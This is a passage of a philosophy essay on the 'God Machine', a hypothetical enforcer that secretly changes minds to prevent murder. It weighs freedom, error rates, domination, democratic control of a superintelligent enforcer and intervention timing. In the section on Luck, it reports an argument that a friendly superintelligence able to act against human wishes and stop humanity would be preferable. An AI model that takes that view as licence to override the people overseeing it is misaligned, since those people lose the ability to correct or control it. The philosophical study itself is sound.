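Persson and Savulescu defend the machine with an example based on a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, your brain contains a mechanism that would force you to make the right decision if you were about to make a wrong one. You consider the reasons and make the right decision on your own, so the mechanism never operates. You seem to deserve as much credit as someone without the mechanism, although you couldn't have decided otherwise. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even when they had no alternative.

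Persson and Savulescu likewise argue that a man who stays in a room because he wants to, without knowing that the door is locked, stays freely. Harris points out that John Locke, who invented the example, thought the man stayed voluntarily but was not at liberty to leave.

Harris offers three cases of his own in which he thinks people lose something, even if they never find out. In one, officials secretly cancel your passport, and you never try to travel. In another, seriously ill people hoard painkillers to end their lives if they need to, and the God Machine replaces the pills with sugar. In the third, it erases Harris's ability to speak Italian while he sleeps, and he dies without having had occasion to use it.

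Both sides can be right, because Frankfurt's example concerns whether a choice is a person's own, and Harris's cases concern which options the person has. The man in the locked room makes his own choice to stay, and he also has one option fewer than he thinks. If room to act is measured by counting options, the God Machine reduces it even if nobody wants to kill. But Harris's cases are persuasive largely because it is valuable to be able to travel, speak Italian and control one's own death. They show that an unused option can be valuable, but they don't show that the option to commit murder is valuable.

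The Frankfurt argument also depends on accuracy, since it works only if the mechanism stays idle whenever people make permissible decisions. Suppose a surgeon is about to make an emergency incision and the God Machine misclassifies it as a stabbing. The machine changes her decision, the patient dies, and she believes she lost her nerve. With a 10 per cent error rate, 100 innocent people a year have a decision replaced without being able to tell.

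If the enforcer makes no errors, the surgeon is safe, but its secrecy still does some harm. A man who once came close to killing someone and then changed his mind can't know whether his conscience stopped him or the enforcer did. If the enforcer announced its interventions, as the sysop does with its error message, he wouldn't have that doubt.

### Interference and domination

Whether a perfect enforcer would still reduce freedom depends partly on what freedom is. On one common view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them, so greater accuracy increases freedom with almost no downside.

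| Each year | 10 per cent error rate | No errors |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people the machine stops | 100 | 0 |
| People murdered | 100 | 0 |
| Would-be murderers the machine stops | 900 | 1,000 |
| People whose minds the machine could change | 8 billion | 8 billion |

The first two rows both count as interference, since murder takes away all of the victim's options. Better accuracy spares 200 people a year from interference, and the only people who face more of it are 100 would-be murderers. If fewer people also wanted to kill, the machine would act less often and interference would fall further.

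The last row doesn't change, and it matters most to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defends a republican account of freedom as the absence of domination. Luck (2024) explains in *Freedom, AI and God* that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis. Here "arbitrary" means that the people affected don't control the power, so even kind and well-judged interference can be arbitrary. One of Pettit's examples is a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any time.

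Sparrow (2013) applies this account to the God Machine in *Better Living Through Chemistry*. He uses Pettit's example of a slave whose benevolent master never gives an order. The master could thwart any of the slave's plans, so most people would say the slave is still not free. The God Machine changes minds only to prevent grave crimes, but it could use the same technique to control any other decision. Sparrow concludes that it takes away people's freedom altogether, even if they would never commit a crime.

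Sparrow later extended the argument to superintelligent AI that is friendly to humans. Luck reports his view that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that people living under such an AI would effectively be its pets. They would fail Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye as equals, without needing to flatter or appease. Consulting people before acting wouldn't be enough. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening to them, but Sparrow doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligence.

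On this account, reducing the error rate from 10 per cent to zero does not weaken the enforcer's power. Greater accuracy might even strengthen it, because a machine that reads intentions more accurately would be more useful to a tyrant.

Luck notes that Pettit himself treats freedom from domination as a matter of degree, so Sparrow goes too far in saying that the God Machine removes freedom altogether. An enforcer that could only block orders for certain genetic sequences would dominate people much less than one that could rewrite their minds. Engineers who want to protect freedom in this sense should therefore limit what the enforcer can do, as well as what it is supposed to do. Limiting its abilities may be impossible if the enforcer is a superintelligence, though it is easy with a simple device.

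People also dominate one another. A woman whose violent husband could kill her is under his power even on days when he is kind. In Bostrom's vulnerable world, anyone able to destroy a city would have some power over everyone living there. An enforcer that missed one attack in ten would reduce this power, and one that missed none would end it, so republicans have a reason to care about accuracy too. But people would then have one master instead of many possible ones, which would be an improvement only if they could control that one or had much less to fear from it.

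### Whether people could control the enforcer

One reply to Sparrow is that designers could fix the enforcer's mandate so firmly that it couldn't act outside it. Sparrow doubts that they could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also questions whether something unable to form certain desires would count as an agent, and therefore as truly intelligent. Luck finds this second doubt unconvincing, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents.

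Harris shares the first doubt. He argues that a machine able to make fine moral judgments would have to think for itself, so nobody could rely on it to follow its programme. It might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to have neither. The children wouldn't know what they were missing, so by the locked-room reasoning they would be no less free.

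Persson and Savulescu imagine an elected assembly that reviews the God Machine and decides borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people who haven't consented, would stay permanently on a black list, and others would stay on a white list of acts the machine must always allow. If members of the assembly were about to move an act off either list, the machine would stop them. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

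The permanent white list would protect people from both the machine and a hostile majority. Most people would have nothing to fear from the permanent black list if it contained only murder and torture. But later generations could not change either list, even to correct a badly worded entry. They could control the enforcer only in the borderline cases that the designers left to the assembly.

Another reply is to let people contest the enforcer's decisions, for example before a court that could overrule it. This can't work for the God Machine as described, because nobody can appeal against an intervention they don't know about. An enforcer that acted openly could be subject to such a court if it couldn't manipulate the judges and the judges could make it obey.

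Greater accuracy could make such a court harder to keep. If the enforcer had a 10 per cent error rate, the court might correct 100 interventions a year, and everybody would see why it was needed. An enforcer that made no errors would leave the court nothing to correct, and voters might decide to close it to save money. On Pettit's account this would be a serious mistake. The benevolent master's power makes the slave unfree even if he never uses it, and a court's power over the enforcer can likewise protect people's freedom even if the judges never use it. The judges would need that power if somebody changed the list, because an enforcer could apply a tyrannical list without error.

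Savulescu and Persson also consider letting people volunteer. They compare volunteers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Sparrow agrees that people may bind themselves in this way. But someone who wants to destroy a city won't volunteer, so a purely voluntary enforcer would miss the people it was built to stop.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but argues that this might not be so bad. He imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. Luck prefers an AI that could act against human interests and would stop them to one that couldn't and would let them do it. He thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons. He compares this with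 parents, who should have power over their children that the children can't control.

Luck also notes that Sparrow's argument would apply to God, who could interfere with anyone and whom nobody could overthrow. People who accept the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects many to find that hard to accept, though some atheists would readily agree.

Luck, like Savulescu and Persson, argues that the loss of freedom may be worth it, which doesn't show that there is no loss. The comparison with parents is imperfect because children grow up. In the God Machine story, they could choose as adults whether to stay connected, but people under a permanent enforcer would never get that choice. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

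Sparrow's more practical objection is that a government could make people docile with any technology that reliably changes their motives, and that this is probably easier than making them good. A society would need strong democratic institutions before it could trust its government with this power, and Sparrow suspects that a society with such institutions could solve its problems without the technology. That may be true of war and climate change, but it is less convincing for the lone attackers Bostrom describes, who would exist even in a very well-governed country.

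### Acting on a forecast

An enforcer that can predict crimes also has to decide when to step in. The original God Machine waits until a murder is inevitable. The 2016 version may act a little sooner, as the person is about to decide. An enforcer that acted weeks earlier would also take away the person's chance to change their mind.

Suppose 100 people start planning a murder in March, and only ten of them would go through with it.

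| Stage | People still planning to kill | People who would go through with it | Share who would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a plan in March | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Buying a weapon in April | 25 | 10 | 60% |
| Standing at the victim's door in May | 11 | 10 | 9% |

If the enforcer can't tell these people apart, stopping them all in March means stopping 90 who would have given up on their own. If the law allows it to be wrong in no more than 10 per cent of cases, it has to wait until May. A better predictor might identify the ten killers in March with only one mistake, and so meet the same standard two months earlier. A legal limit on errors would therefore not prevent earlier intervention. As predictions improved, it would permit it. (Current AI systems are far too poor at predicting what individuals will do for this to be possible yet.)

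If the error rate falls to zero, the 90 people who would have given up are safe no matter when the enforcer acts. The other ten lose two months in which they could have reconsidered. By assumption they wouldn't have, so this is another option they would never have used, like Harris's cancelled passport. But the chance to reconsider is worth having, unlike the option of murder. An enforcer fast enough to stop a knife at the last moment can leave people that chance with little harm, so it should usually wait.

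Some cases call for earlier intervention. Nobody can recall a plague after its release, so the enforcer would need a larger margin of safety. Young points out that waiting can also harm the intended victim. Someone who trusted the God Machine might feel no more real fear of an attacker than of a horror film, but would still learn that an acquaintance wanted them dead. Stepping in earlier would avoid the confrontation.

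Accuracy doesn't justify punishing people in advance. Suppose an enforcer imprisons people in March because it predicts they will commit murder in May. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, one prisoner in ten would never have killed anyone. Even if it makes no errors, it is punishing people who haven't killed anyone yet. The enforcer could protect the victims just as well by stopping the attackers at the door in May, and nobody would spend months in prison for a crime they hadn't committed.

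The enforcer could still use an early forecast. Sparrow distinguishes moral education, which gives people reasons and allows them to argue back, from biomedical manipulation, which treats them as objects. Consistent with this distinction, the enforcer could warn a man in March that it knew what he was planning, or ask someone he trusted to talk to him. If he gave up the plan, the decision would be his own. A mistaken warning would upset him and might make him more guarded, but would do much less harm than a mistaken arrest. If he ignored the warning, the enforcer could still stop him at the door.
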